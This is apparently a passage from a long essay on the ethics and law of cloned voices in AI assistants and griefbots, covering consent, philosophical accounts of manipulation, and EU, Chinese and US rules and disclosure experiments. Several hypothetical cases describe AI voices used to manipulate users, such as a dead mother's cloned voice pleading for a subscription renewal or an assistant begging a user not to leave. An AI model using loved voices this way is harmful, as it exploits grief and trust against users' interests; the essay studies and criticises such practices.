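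Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice, whether or not they are famous, including simulations that listeners can readily identify as theirs. The right passes to heirs for ten years after death and can last longer if they keep using the voice commercially. But the rule on voices is aimed at people who make them available to the public, so it probably doesn't cover a widow who talks to a clone of her husband's voice at home.

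There is no equivalent federal law. The NO FAKES bill, reintroduced in Congress in 2025, would give people a right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. It would limit licences granted by adults to ten years, after which companies would have to ask again.

Denmark is closer to a general rule. On 8 October 2026 its culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill to ban sharing realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without consent, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Satire would remain legal, and courts would decide what counts as satire. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) adds that the satire exception would not cover misinformation that seriously endangers others.

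Stampe hopes the law will take effect at the new year, later than previously planned. *Copyright extension* (Teilmann-Lock, 2025) gave a start date of 31 March 2026, and the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) expected July. The 2025 draft protected performers' work from imitation until 50 years after the year of their death. EPRS explains that the law would give people a legal basis for asking platforms to remove an imitation under the EU's Digital Services Act. That would be useful to a family like Qiao's, but it would probably do nothing about a griefbot that nobody shares.

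The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives living people rights to see and delete their data, but Spitale and Germani note that recital 27 excludes the dead. If someone uploads a family's messages, a living brother may be able to demand that the company delete what he wrote, while his dead mother has no such right over her words or voice unless national law gives her one.

*Governing ghostbots* (Harbinja, Edwards and McVey, 2023) proposes an enforceable "do not bot me" clause that would let people object in advance to being recreated after death. The clause would settle the easiest cases with few drawbacks. It would not protect anyone who died without thinking of it, so lawmakers would still have to decide whether to treat silence as consent. A reasonable compromise would be to allow private use unless the person had refused, but to require recorded permission for anything public or commercial.

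### What is a listener's consent worth?

A listener can consent only if they have a real chance to refuse. Bommer's wife said she was unsure whether she would use the AI version of him after he died. However enthusiastic he was, he could not make that choice for her, and she might have found it hard to ignore something he made while he was dying. Spitale and Germani imagine relatives adding to the pressure by asking, "Why are you not talking to Dad's bot - don't you miss him?" Some people also have good reasons to avoid an AI version of someone who has died, such as a survivor of domestic abuse who comes across one of their abuser.

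Grieving people can still make decisions. Widows arrange funerals and sell houses, and it would be insulting to tell them they can't choose what to listen to. But consent given in the week after a funeral is weak evidence of what someone will want a year later. It also can't be fully informed, because nobody knows yet whether griefbots prolong grief. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend warnings like those that protect people with photosensitive epilepsy, but doctors already know that flashing lights can trigger seizures in those patients.

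Companies could partly address this by letting consent expire after a month or two and asking again. They should ask in writing or in a stock voice, because if the clone asks a widow whether she wants to keep talking, saying no may feel like leaving her husband. They also shouldn't approach families first. Spitale and Germani describe a company that builds an avatar of someone's late grandfather without being asked, then offers the family a conversation for $9.99 a month. The family could still refuse, but only after learning that the avatar exists.

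Children are in a weaker position because they may not understand what they are agreeing to. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska cite the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who found that children could regard interactive toys as "alive enough" to befriend. Other research suggests that even young children without religious teaching tend to believe the mind survives death. So being told that Mum is now a computer program might mean something quite different to a six-year-old than to her father.

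Parents usually consent for their children, but a surviving parent is grieving too and may be carrying out a promise to the one who died. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would restrict griefbots to adults, though they accept that the exact age limit needs more study. An adults-only rule seems right for open-ended conversation with young children, given how little anyone knows about the effects. It is harder to defend for a 17-year-old, or for a recording in which a dying mother only reads a story.

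A person with dementia may forget what she consented to before the conversation ends. She may understand that she is about to hear a copy of her son's voice, agree to it, and ten minutes later believe he is on the phone. She could give permission earlier in her illness, while she still understands what she is choosing. Ronald Dworkin thought that a person's earlier, considered wishes should govern her later care, but Rebecca Dresser replied that carers should put the patient's present experience first.

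Her son may also make decisions for her. He would then be consenting both as the voice's owner and on behalf of its listener, and he may badly want the clone to work because he can't visit. Someone else, such as a nurse or a sister, should have a say. The woman can still show whether she wants it to continue, even if she can no longer explain why. If she cries or turns away when the clone speaks, staff should switch it off, whatever she or her son signed.

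## Which choices of voice count as manipulation?

A voice can manipulate a listener even if she consented to it. For example, she can freely choose her dead mother's voice for stories, and the company can later use it to talk her into renewing her subscription. Her consent may also be invalid if she was manipulated into giving it, a view medical ethicists widely hold, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018).

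Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and with coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. They disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, and the answer affects which voices a company may use. Suppose Elena pays for an assistant that reads to her in her late mother's voice. A week before her subscription runs out, the voice says, "Don't let me go yet, darling." Elena knows the company is responsible for the line and wants her money, but she feels guilty and renews.

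### Must manipulation be hidden?

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. People who know about an influence can weigh it up or guard against it, so the decision is still theirs. The definition explains why people feel like puppets when they discover they have been manipulated. It also separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open.

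Nobody can trace every effect a voice has on them, so the definition needs a limit. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum base it on the assumptions people normally rely on. Smokers who see a frightening picture on a cigarette packet know roughly who put it there and why. If they learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to require the pictures, hoping smokers would drink instead, they would rightly feel manipulated. Similarly, customers probably assume an assistant has a warm voice because people find it pleasant. If the company chose it because lonely customers spend more when they hear it, the influence is hidden, even though anyone can hear the warmth.

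On this account, the company doesn't manipulate Elena, because she knows who is asking and why. Klenk rejects the account in *(Online) manipulation* (2021) because of cases like hers. In one, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father tells his daughter that he and her mother will be "sick with fear" if she goes to New York, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. His tactics are obvious but still seem manipulative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would reply that if the daughter couldn't resist, her father coerced her, and if she could, she simply acted on a bad reason. This is consistent, but it means that a loved voice doesn't manipulate a listener who recognizes the tactic and is still swayed by it, which is one of the things people most fear.

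Klenk also objects that, under this account, whether someone was manipulated depends on how alert they were. Suppose a company secretly mixes each customer's voice into its assistant's, and one customer happens to recognise her own. The company treated her as it treated everyone else, yet the account implies that it didn't manipulate her. The account also suggests that governments could solve the problem by training customers to listen more carefully. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum have a partial answer, because they also criticise "manipulative practices", which a reasonable person would expect to manipulate people, even if they don't always succeed.

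A clone of the listener's own voice is a harder case. Players in the trust game run by Schanke and colleagues still trusted a clone of their own voice when they knew that their partner was an AI. But the researchers didn't tell them that the voice copied theirs, so part of the influence may have stayed hidden. On this account, a company that disclosed both facts would not be manipulating listeners, however much unearned trust they still placed in the clone.

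### Reasons and feelings

Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis, and would cover subliminal advertising if it worked as well as people imagine. It doesn't cover Elena, who thinks about the offer before she accepts it. A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, but that would include dressing up for a job interview or using a kind voice to put people at ease.

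Massimo Renzo's version avoids both problems. He argues that manipulators use people's reasoning instead of bypassing it. They intentionally interfere with someone's efforts to respond to reasons, so that the person does the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. Elena may have good reasons to renew, such as enjoying the stories, but her mother's feelings about it aren't among them, because her mother is dead. On Renzo's account, the plea is manipulative even if the subscription is good value.

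The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is difficult to decide which reasons count. Suppose a man takes his heart tablets only because his daughter asks him to. His doctor may think he should take them for his heart, but he may consider pleasing his daughter the best reason he has. People we love give us reasons that strangers can't. A clone of the daughter's voice can exploit this by making it seem that she has asked when she hasn't. If she did ask, and the clone only passes on her request, it is much less clear that anyone has interfered with his reasoning.

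Robert Noggle's influential 1996 account also covers feelings. Noggle holds that beliefs should be true, emotions should fit the situation, and people should pay attention to what matters for their choice. Manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such ideals. Elena's guilt doesn't fit her situation, because cancelling would hurt nobody. If the company knows this and tries to make her feel guilty, it is manipulating her, even though she can see what it is doing.

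The ideals that matter here are the manipulator's own, which *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* describes as the norms that the influencer endorses. This standard excuses people who are honestly mistaken, such as a nurse who recommends a useless tablet because she believes in it. But it also excuses a company founder who sincerely believes that the dead speak through his software and that Elena ought to feel guilty. Some philosophers prefer an objective standard, which would count the founder as a manipulator but make it harder to excuse the nurse.

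In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk objects that Noggle's account doesn't cover pressure. He imagines a husband who cooks horribly and tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. Her belief that he might do it may well be true, and her alarm fits the situation. In a newer theory, from 2025, Noggle treats manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake, and says pressure works by making people act against their better judgement. That fits Elena if she thinks the subscription is a waste of money but can't bring herself to cancel. It fits the wife less well, because eating a bad lunch to stop her husband hurting himself may be sensible.

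### Carelessness

Klenk thinks the answer depends on how the influencer chose the method. On his account, someone acts manipulatively if they want another person to do, think or feel something, and don't care whether their method reveals any reasons that person may have for doing so. If they would have chosen the same method even if it revealed no such reasons, they are acting manipulatively. (His paper gives the opposite answer in an example about notifications from a meditation app, but his definition implies this one.) Elena's company would presumably have used her mother's voice whether or not it helped her see the value of the subscription, so its plea is manipulative.

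This account works well for software that chooses voices automatically. Jia and colleagues recommended that companies match the voice of a sales call to the situation, and a company could let an algorithm try dozens of voices and keep whichever led to the most sales. The algorithm might choose a voice that frightens old people, even though nobody at the company intended that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible responses, including that such software manipulates people only in a looser sense, and that its influence is manipulative if the designers didn't take enough care to prevent this. If a company measured sales for every voice but never checked whether customers understood the offer, that would be good evidence that it was careless.

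An obvious objection to Klenk's definition is that it makes much ordinary selling manipulative, since few shops care whether their background music helps customers reason. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. Parents often get small children to brush their teeth in ways that don't show them why they should, and that is usually fine. But then calling a voice manipulative in his sense does much less to settle whether a company should be allowed to use it.

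A stricter test comes from work on "dark patterns", designs that steer users against their own interests. Kuch and colleagues adopt a definition from Shamsudhin and Jotterand, who wrote about social robots. Under it, a persuasive design is a dark pattern only if it meets three conditions: the designer intends to persuade, the resulting action serves the persuader and isn't in the user's best interest, and the methods are deceptive and covert. A design that meets all three is very hard to defend. But a design that doesn't may still be wrong, and the plea to Elena fails the third condition because nothing about it is covert.

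### Seven cases

The table applies these accounts to seven uses of a voice, assuming the voice works as intended. The second column uses Renzo's version of the idea about reason, and the third uses Noggle's original account. In the medicine case, the patient thinks her daughter is really speaking, and the medicine is good for the patient.

| | Hidden influence | Interference with reasons | Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | Carelessness about reasons | Dark pattern |
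|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm default voice, chosen because people find it pleasant | No | No | No | Yes, if the company wants to increase use and doesn't care why people use it | No |
| Celebrity voice that the user picks for jokes and weather | No | No | No | No | No |
| Dead mother's voice that the user picks for stories | No | No | No | No | No |
| The same voice pleading for a renewal | No, if the user knows who wants the money | Yes | Yes, if the company thinks guilt is inappropriate | Yes | No, if the plea is open |
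| Daughter's clone urging a patient to take medicine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if staff only want her to swallow it | No, because it is in her interest |
| Unnoticed blend of the user's own voice, recommending products | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company thinks the extra trust is unearned | Yes | Only if buying is against the user's interest |
| Cloned relative in a scam | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

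Neither the celebrity's voice nor the storytelling mother's counts as manipulation on any account. Elena wanted to hear stories in her mother's voice, and she got them. A voice therefore isn't manipulative merely because the listener loves it or because a company makes money from it.

The accounts disagree most about the plea for a renewal. Under the hidden-influence account it isn't manipulation, on the assumption that people can defend themselves against an influence they know about. The evidence for this is mixed. In Forehand and Perkins' study of commercials, recognising a well-liked actor seemed to cancel his effect on students' stated opinions, but not on their quicker reactions. An actor selling cars is also easier to resist than one's mother asking not to be abandoned. If the company chose her voice because it expected guilt to work even on people who can see exactly what it is doing,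 it seems better to call this open manipulation than to say it isn't manipulation.

The medicine case shows the limits of the dark-pattern test, which allows staff to deceive a patient as long as the tablet is good for her. The other accounts all give grounds to condemn the deception. Whether they give grounds to condemn the use of the voice is less certain if a nurse explains that it is a copy of her daughter's and that the daughter agreed to its use, because nothing important is then hidden and the patient has a true belief about who is speaking. Renzo might still object if she takes the tablet only out of affection. On Klenk's account, the answer would depend on whether the staff hoped the voice would help her understand why she needs the tablet.

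Nobody has shown that the unnoticed blend persuades anyone. If it has no effect, it can't count as manipulation on the hidden-influence account, which requires success, or as a dark pattern, which requires a resulting action. Noggle and Klenk define manipulation by what the influencer attempts, so they can condemn the company now. This is an advantage because there is so little evidence about what loved voices make people do, and a company shouldn't be able to excuse a secret blend by pointing out that it may not have worked.

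The scam counts as manipulation under every account in the table, though this is harder to show if the bypassing account is taken literally. A mother who believes kidnappers have her daughter is reasoning sensibly when she decides to pay. The scammer has given her a false belief and relies on her to reason correctly from it.

### What changes the verdict

Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics, finding the feature that prompted an accusation of manipulation and asking whether it is a problem often matters more than agreeing on a definition. This approach works well for voices, because small changes to a case can reverse the verdict even when the voice sounds the same.

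One such change is who chose the voice. Kuch and colleagues discourage using familiar voices by default in robots and AI systems, but can imagine letting users give a particular voice to a robot they own, since the choice protects the user's autonomy. It does so only for the uses the user chose. Elena chose her mother's voice for stories, but the company decided to use it for the sales pitch. She would have much less to complain about if she had asked for reminders about the subscription in that voice.

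It also matters whom the request benefits. A reminder to water the plants benefits the person who set it, while a plea to renew a subscription mainly benefits the company. Many requests benefit both sides, and the dark-pattern test handles these badly. A nursing home wants a resident to take her tablets because they treat her illness, but also because arguing with her takes up staff time. One way to tell these motives apart is to ask what the staff would do if she gave a good reason for refusing. If they would call the doctor, they are using the cloned voice for her benefit, but if they would play it again, they are probably using it for their own.

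A loved voice can also suggest that its owner endorses the message. Kuch and colleagues advise designers not to imply endorsement by the original speaker or suggest that the system is a continuation of that person. Telling listeners that they are hearing an AI isn't enough to prevent this. A woman who hears medical advice in the voice of her sister, a doctor, may know that software is speaking and still suppose that her sister approved the advice. The voice carries useful information if the sister did approve it, but otherwise it gives the woman a false reason to trust the advice, which a stock voice wouldn't do.

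The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation, when it is wrong, breaks the terms of the relationship between the two people, which helps explain why this feels like a violation. A mother may ask things of her daughter that a company may not, such as to remember her and to visit her. Elena is the company's customer, and the company used the mother-daughter relationship to get something that it wasn't entitled to from a customer.

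The same plea is worse when the listener is less able to resist it. Kuch and colleagues warn that users in education and healthcare may find it harder to tell simulation from reality, which would make them easier to manipulate. A widow in the month after a funeral may understand that the voice is simulated and still find it almost impossible to say no. Unlike an ordinary shop, a company that sells dead people's voices can hardly claim not to know that a customer is grieving.

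Still, it is dangerous to appeal to vulnerability too freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can use the claim that manipulation undermines choice to dismiss choices they disapprove of, especially those made by people with less power. Assuming that every mourner who buys a griefbot has been manipulated gives others an excuse to ignore what mourners say they want. It is safer to restrict what companies may do with the voice than to declare that customers can't choose it.

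Finally, the voice should be easy to change. Pias and colleagues call for clear disclosure when an assistant is designed to persuade, and for users to control how it sounds. If Elena could switch to a stock voice with one command, she could hear the offer again in a voice that isn't her mother's. But if the company buried the setting in a menu, or warned her that switching would delete her mother's voice, the control itself would become a source of pressure.

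Even an easy control helps only if the listener wants to use it, and the people whom a loved voice affects most may be the least willing to turn it off. A better rule would have the assistant switch to a stock voice automatically whenever it asks for money, personal information or a longer contract. Elena could then listen to the stories without having to stay on her guard.

### Is some influence unavoidable?

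Defenders of loved voices can fairly say that no company can release an assistant that speaks without any tone. Even a flat voice can affect listeners, as it did in the shopping experiment by Pias and colleagues. If every voice influences people, it may seem unfair to accuse a company of manipulation for choosing one that listeners like.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to answer a similar defence of "nudges", which are subtle changes to how options are presented. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a crowded subway car, where he can't avoid bumping into people. That doesn't excuse him when he deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, a company has to give its assistant some tone, but it doesn't have to search for the one that makes grieving customers renew their subscriptions.

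This answers the claim that influence is always innocent because it is unavoidable, but it doesn't settle how warm an assistant may sound. Suppose two companies release the same gentle voice, one because old people find it easy to understand and the other because old people buy more when they hear it. On the accounts of Noggle and Klenk, only the second company might be manipulating anyone, yet customers of both hear the same thing. An outsider can't tell the two companies apart without seeing their records. A company may also have had both motives, and neither account specifies how much the sales motive can count before the choice becomes manipulative.

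Another defence is that people choose the voices they like and often want them to be persuasive. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that an independent person wouldn't reject all manipulation. Her main example is romance, in which people often present themselves in ways meant to stir the other person's feelings. With voices, the best example may be a man who wants to stop smoking and asks his assistant to scold him in his late father's voice whenever he mentions cigarettes. The scolding may work by making him feel guilty, but he arranged it himself, for his own purposes, and can end it.

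It would be patronising to forbid this. But the man's choice doesn't justify what Elena's company did, because he chose what the voice would ask of him as well as the voice itself, while she chose only the voice. It is harder to decide what the assistant should do when he wants a cigarette at eleven at night and tells his father's voice to be quiet. It can respect the decision he made on Monday or the one he is making now. An off switch that always works would respect the later decision but make the arrangement nearly useless. None of the accounts settles which decision is more truly his, and people could reasonably want different settings.

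The strongest defence is that a good end can justify manipulation. Very few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. If an interrogator could find a hidden bomb by playing on a terrorist's emotions, most people would want him to do it. A common view is that manipulation counts against an action but something more important can outweigh it. On that view, using a daughter's cloned voice could be justified if it got a confused patient to take a drug that saved her life. It would still have been better to get her to take it without manipulation, if anyone could.

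*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons to be cautious about manipulation even when its goal seems good. First, it takes away people's agency and insults their dignity. Second, manipulators override the choice of the person whose life is at stake, who often knows more about it, and may themselves lack important information. This second reason applies even to someone who cares only about results. For example, a nurse who uses a cloned voice to overcome a patient's refusal to take a tablet may never learn that it hurts to swallow.

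The staff should first ask why the patient refuses, then try a plain explanation, a different form of the drug or a call from her real daughter. Often one of these will work, and the staff won't need the cloned voice. A smoke alarm that speaks in a mother's voice raises less concern because it gives her child a true and urgent reason to get up.

A woman with severe dementia may refuse a drug she badly needs, be unable to explain why, and calm down only when she thinks her daughter is with her. Even if the benefit of imitating her daughter's voice can outweigh the manipulation, her nurse still has to judge whether it does in this case, and whether it still does on the fortieth evening. The decision is easier to defend if the daughter agreed, a doctor has looked for pain, and someone other than the busy nurse reviews it regularly. These precautions make abuse less likely, but they don't settle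 how much deception a medical benefit justifies. Reasonable people could disagree about that even if they agreed on every fact about the patient.

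## What do laws and company rules forbid, and do warnings protect listeners?

No major law forbids an AI assistant from using a loved voice to sell things to an adult. The closest rules ban manipulation in general, and most of the others only require companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Telling Elena this would have done little to protect her, because she already knew it when her late mother's voice pleaded with her and she renewed her subscription.

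### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans a short list of AI practices. Two of the bans could cover voices. In July 2026 an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added bans on AI-generated sexual material but did not change these two.

Article 5(1)(a) deals with harmful manipulation. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, breaks it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

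1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Elena's assistant meets the first condition. The second is harder to establish because she knew who wanted her money. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban as aimed at manipulation that people don't notice, which is close to the hidden-influence account. But recital 29 of the Act, which is not binding but guides interpretation, also mentions techniques that people are aware of and still can't resist. A plea in a dead mother's voice could well be such a technique.

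The Act's third condition is that the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. Nobody can prove this about Elena alone, but a company's own sales tests might prove it about its customers as a group. Suppose a company randomly assigns customers to get either the plea or a plain notice, and 70% renew after the plea and 60% after the notice. Then about one in seven of the renewals after the plea was due to it, although no one could say which. The company could still argue that every customer knew the price and the terms, and so made an informed decision.

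The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate. This matters for a company that lets an algorithm pick whichever voice sells best.

I think Elena's case fails the fourth condition because recital 29 refers to sufficiently important effects on health or financial interests, and a year's renewal costs about $120 at $9.99 a month, the price Spitale and Germani gave for one unsolicited avatar. A widow on a small pension who gives in to repeated pleas and spends thousands would have a much better case. Psychological harm would be hard to establish while nobody knows whether griefbots prolong grief.

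Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, even without a manipulative technique. The vulnerability must come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and the harm must be significant. A nursing home resident with dementia clearly qualifies, but a grieving woman of 40 probably doesn't. The *EU Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* treat loneliness as too general to count as a specific social situation, and the same presumably applies to grief.

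An older law, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, fits Elena's case better. It bans aggressive selling that leads consumers into transactions they would not otherwise have made, whether or not the harm is significant. One factor it lists is whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. It also bans a trader outright from telling consumers that the trader's own job or livelihood is at risk unless they buy. "Don't let me go yet, darling" makes much the same appeal on behalf of someone who has died.

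### What Europe makes companies disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The requirement does not apply where this is obvious, but the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* calls that exception narrow.

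Providers must also mark synthetic audio in a machine-readable form. New systems have had to comply since 2 August, while those already on the market had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Listeners can't hear the marking, though it may help a platform or a bank recognise cloned speech.

Article 50 requires people who use AI professionally to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* points out that the definition of a deepfake depends on resemblance to existing people, not on intent to harm. A friendly clone of a living daughter could therefore count. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the definition covers clones of the dead, or clones that nobody would mistake for the real person. Breaches of Article 50 carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide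 turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation.

On 20 July, the European Commission approved the content of its guidelines on these duties. According to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in every language. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page, last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and provides the translations.

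None of these duties requires a company to explain why it chose a voice. An assistant could announce that it is an AI version of Elena's mother, deliver the plea and still comply fully with Article 50.

### China's rules on humanlike AI

China regulates emotional influence more directly. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction, including by voice. They would cover a griefbot, but not an assistant that only answers questions or helps with work. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) concludes that the rules are unlikely to apply to providers outside China.

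The consultation draft of December 2025 would have banned services that simulate an older user's relatives or other people with a specific relationship to them. The final text has no such ban, though summaries of the draft, such as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*, still mention one. Companies must instead guide older users towards healthy use, display risk warnings prominently and respond promptly when these users ask for help.

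The ban would have protected some older people from exploitation. It would also have stopped an 80-year-old from listening to an AI imitation of her late husband while letting her 50-year-old daughter do so, which is hard to justify if the older woman's mind is sound. Companies still may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners. On a plain reading, this rules out the griefbot that a dying mother leaves to her eight-year-old son in Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's scenario.

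For adults, the rules ban psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and damages their lawful interests. The harm doesn't have to be significant, so Elena's $120 might be enough. The draft also listed false promises that seriously affect users' behaviour, but the final list leaves them out. That item would have fit the clone that tells a mother her son is coming at five o'clock.

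Another rule requires companies to end the service promptly when a user asks to leave, including by voice, and forbids them from continuing the conversation to keep the user there. If Elena had said "stop" and the assistant had begged her in her mother's voice to stay, the company would have broken this rule. The rule applies less clearly to a plea made a week before the renewal date.

If no other law sets a penalty, fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. Fines this size would matter little to a large company, but regulators can also shut a service down. The rules prompted Alibaba and ByteDance to disable persona features in their chatbots, according to Caixin Global's *China's First AI Companion Rules to Curb Addiction, Protect Minors* (2026). ByteDance makes Doubao, which most of the mourners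 in Li and Lan's study had used as a griefbot.

### American rules on companions and robocalls

US state legislatures have passed similar laws on disclosure and user safety, as IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* notes. New York's law, which has applied since November 2025, requires companies to tell users of an AI companion that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. The law also requires companies to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide.

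California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice only where a reasonable person might mistake the AI for a human. It also requires a reminder every three hours for users the company knows are minors, and lets people harmed by a violation sue. The law exempts smart speakers, but only if they don't sustain a relationship across conversations or produce output likely to stir the user's emotions. A speaker that read bedtime stories to a boy in his dead grandmother's voice could easily lose that exemption. Its maker would still have little to disclose, because the boy asked for the voice and knows it is an AI.

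Xin Yanyan's *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026) compares these two state laws with China's draft. Xin argues that the American approach lets users decide how close to get to an AI and intervenes only in extreme cases such as self-harm, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to shape the relationship itself. The comparison is mostly fair, although China moved somewhat closer to the American position when it removed the ban on simulated relatives.

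In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. A month earlier, robocalls imitating President Biden's voice had told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. The Act generally forbids calls using an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the person called has agreed beforehand. People can sue for $500 for each illegal call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

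Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, federal judges no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of this law in private lawsuits, but it is hard to see how synthetic speech could not count as artificial. The FCC's ruling helps victims and state prosecutors take legal action against callers they can find. A criminal who pretends to be a kidnapped daughter is already breaking more serious laws. The ruling applies to telephone calls, not to voice assistants in the home.

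### What companies promise

Companies that make general assistants mostly avoid the problem by offering a fixed set of voices, as Amazon does with Alexa+ and OpenAI does in ChatGPT's voice mode. Their written policies mainly address deception. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, ban impersonation and the use of someone's voice without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. They also forbid customers from manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities. Google's generative AI policy bans impersonating anyone, living or dead, without explicit disclosure and in order to deceive, so a labelled griefbot would seem to comply.

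Voice-cloning companies differ in the proof of consent they demand. Microsoft requires customers of its custom voice service to supply a recording of the speaker giving consent. ElevenLabs has asked the speaker to read a text aloud for its professional clones, but for its instant clones it has relied on customers to confirm that they have the right to use the voice. When the American magazine Consumer Reports examined six cloning products in early 2025, four had no technical way to check that the speaker had consented.

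These checks protect the voice's owner and make some scams harder. They don't protect a listener from a voice that the company cloned with permission. A general ban on manipulation applies in principle, but the policies don't specify what an assistant may ask for in a relative's cloned voice, and most of them govern what customers do. Outsiders can't tell from the policies whether the company tests how its own voices affect subscription renewals.

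### Two experiments on disclosure

These laws all rely on disclosure as a remedy, and companies have some reason to fear it. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) reports the field experiment on loan renewals that Schanke and colleagues discussed, which randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from people or from a voice chatbot. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. With a drop that large, if 20 customers in 100 would otherwise have bought, only about four would still buy.

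Customers who knew the caller was a chatbot bought less and sometimes ended the call early, because they thought it was less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The calls were highly structured, so disclosure would hardly have changed how well the chatbot performed. Disclosure seems to have made people suspicious of the caller without helping them judge the loan. That suspicion protects people who don't need to borrow, but some who needed the money may have hung up on a good offer.

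Disclosure had a much smaller effect in the second experiment. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) describes a study with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. The company's chatbot phoned 11,000 drivers, some of whom were told that the caller was a machine. Disclosure reduced their response rate by about 11%.

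The two percentages measure different outcomes, a purchase in one case and a response in the other. The requests also differed, because a driver who wants work has a reason to hear about a load whoever is calling, while a customer may need a lot of trust to take on debt. The 79.7% figure is therefore not a general estimate of disclosure's effect.

Xu, Dai and Yan also made the chatbot sound more human, for example by adding interjections. According to their *Online Appendix to "Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design"*, this offset the negative effect of disclosure, and the platform later adopted the humanlike speech. The change made sense for the platform, and perhaps for the drivers too, since the calls brought them work. But it is awkward for regulators, because a law that requires disclosure but doesn't restrict the voice gives companies a reason to make the voice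 warmer. A loved voice might restore more of the lost trust than a few interjections can.

That last step is a guess, because both experiments played stock voices to strangers, and nobody has tested whether a relative's voice can offset the effect of disclosure. The closest result comes from the trust game, where Schanke and colleagues found no evidence that learning the partner was an AI weakened the effect of the player's own cloned voice.

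### Why knowing may not be enough

The loan customers presumably thought a person was calling, so disclosure corrected a false belief. Elena already knows she is paying for an imitation of her mother, but she feels guilty anyway, much as people cry at films they know are fiction.

Speech can also affect judgement when the listener knows that a machine produced it. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 Americans used what appeared to be a language model, which answered either in text alone or in text with speech. People rated the information as more accurate when they could also hear it, although hearing an answer is no evidence that it is true. This finding covers only people's ratings, and the experiment didn't involve a familiar voice, but it shows that people can overrate a speaking system without mistaking it for a person.

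Listeners can correct for a voice's influence only if they suspect it, guess how strong it is and have enough attention to spare. Even then, the correction may not change their first reactions, as in Forehand and Perkins' study of commercials. A notice that the voice is artificial doesn't indicate how large a correction to make. The notice may also come too early. Elena may hear it at seven o'clock, listen to a story for an hour and get the plea at eight, when she is no longer thinking about the notice.

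Frequent reminders would solve the timing problem, but they may do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper whose authors fear that reminders could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated. They accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts if companies word and time them carefully. Their concern is an argument rather than a trial result, but it seems especially plausible for griefbots, because telling a widow every two hours that she isn't talking to her husband also reminds her that he is dead.

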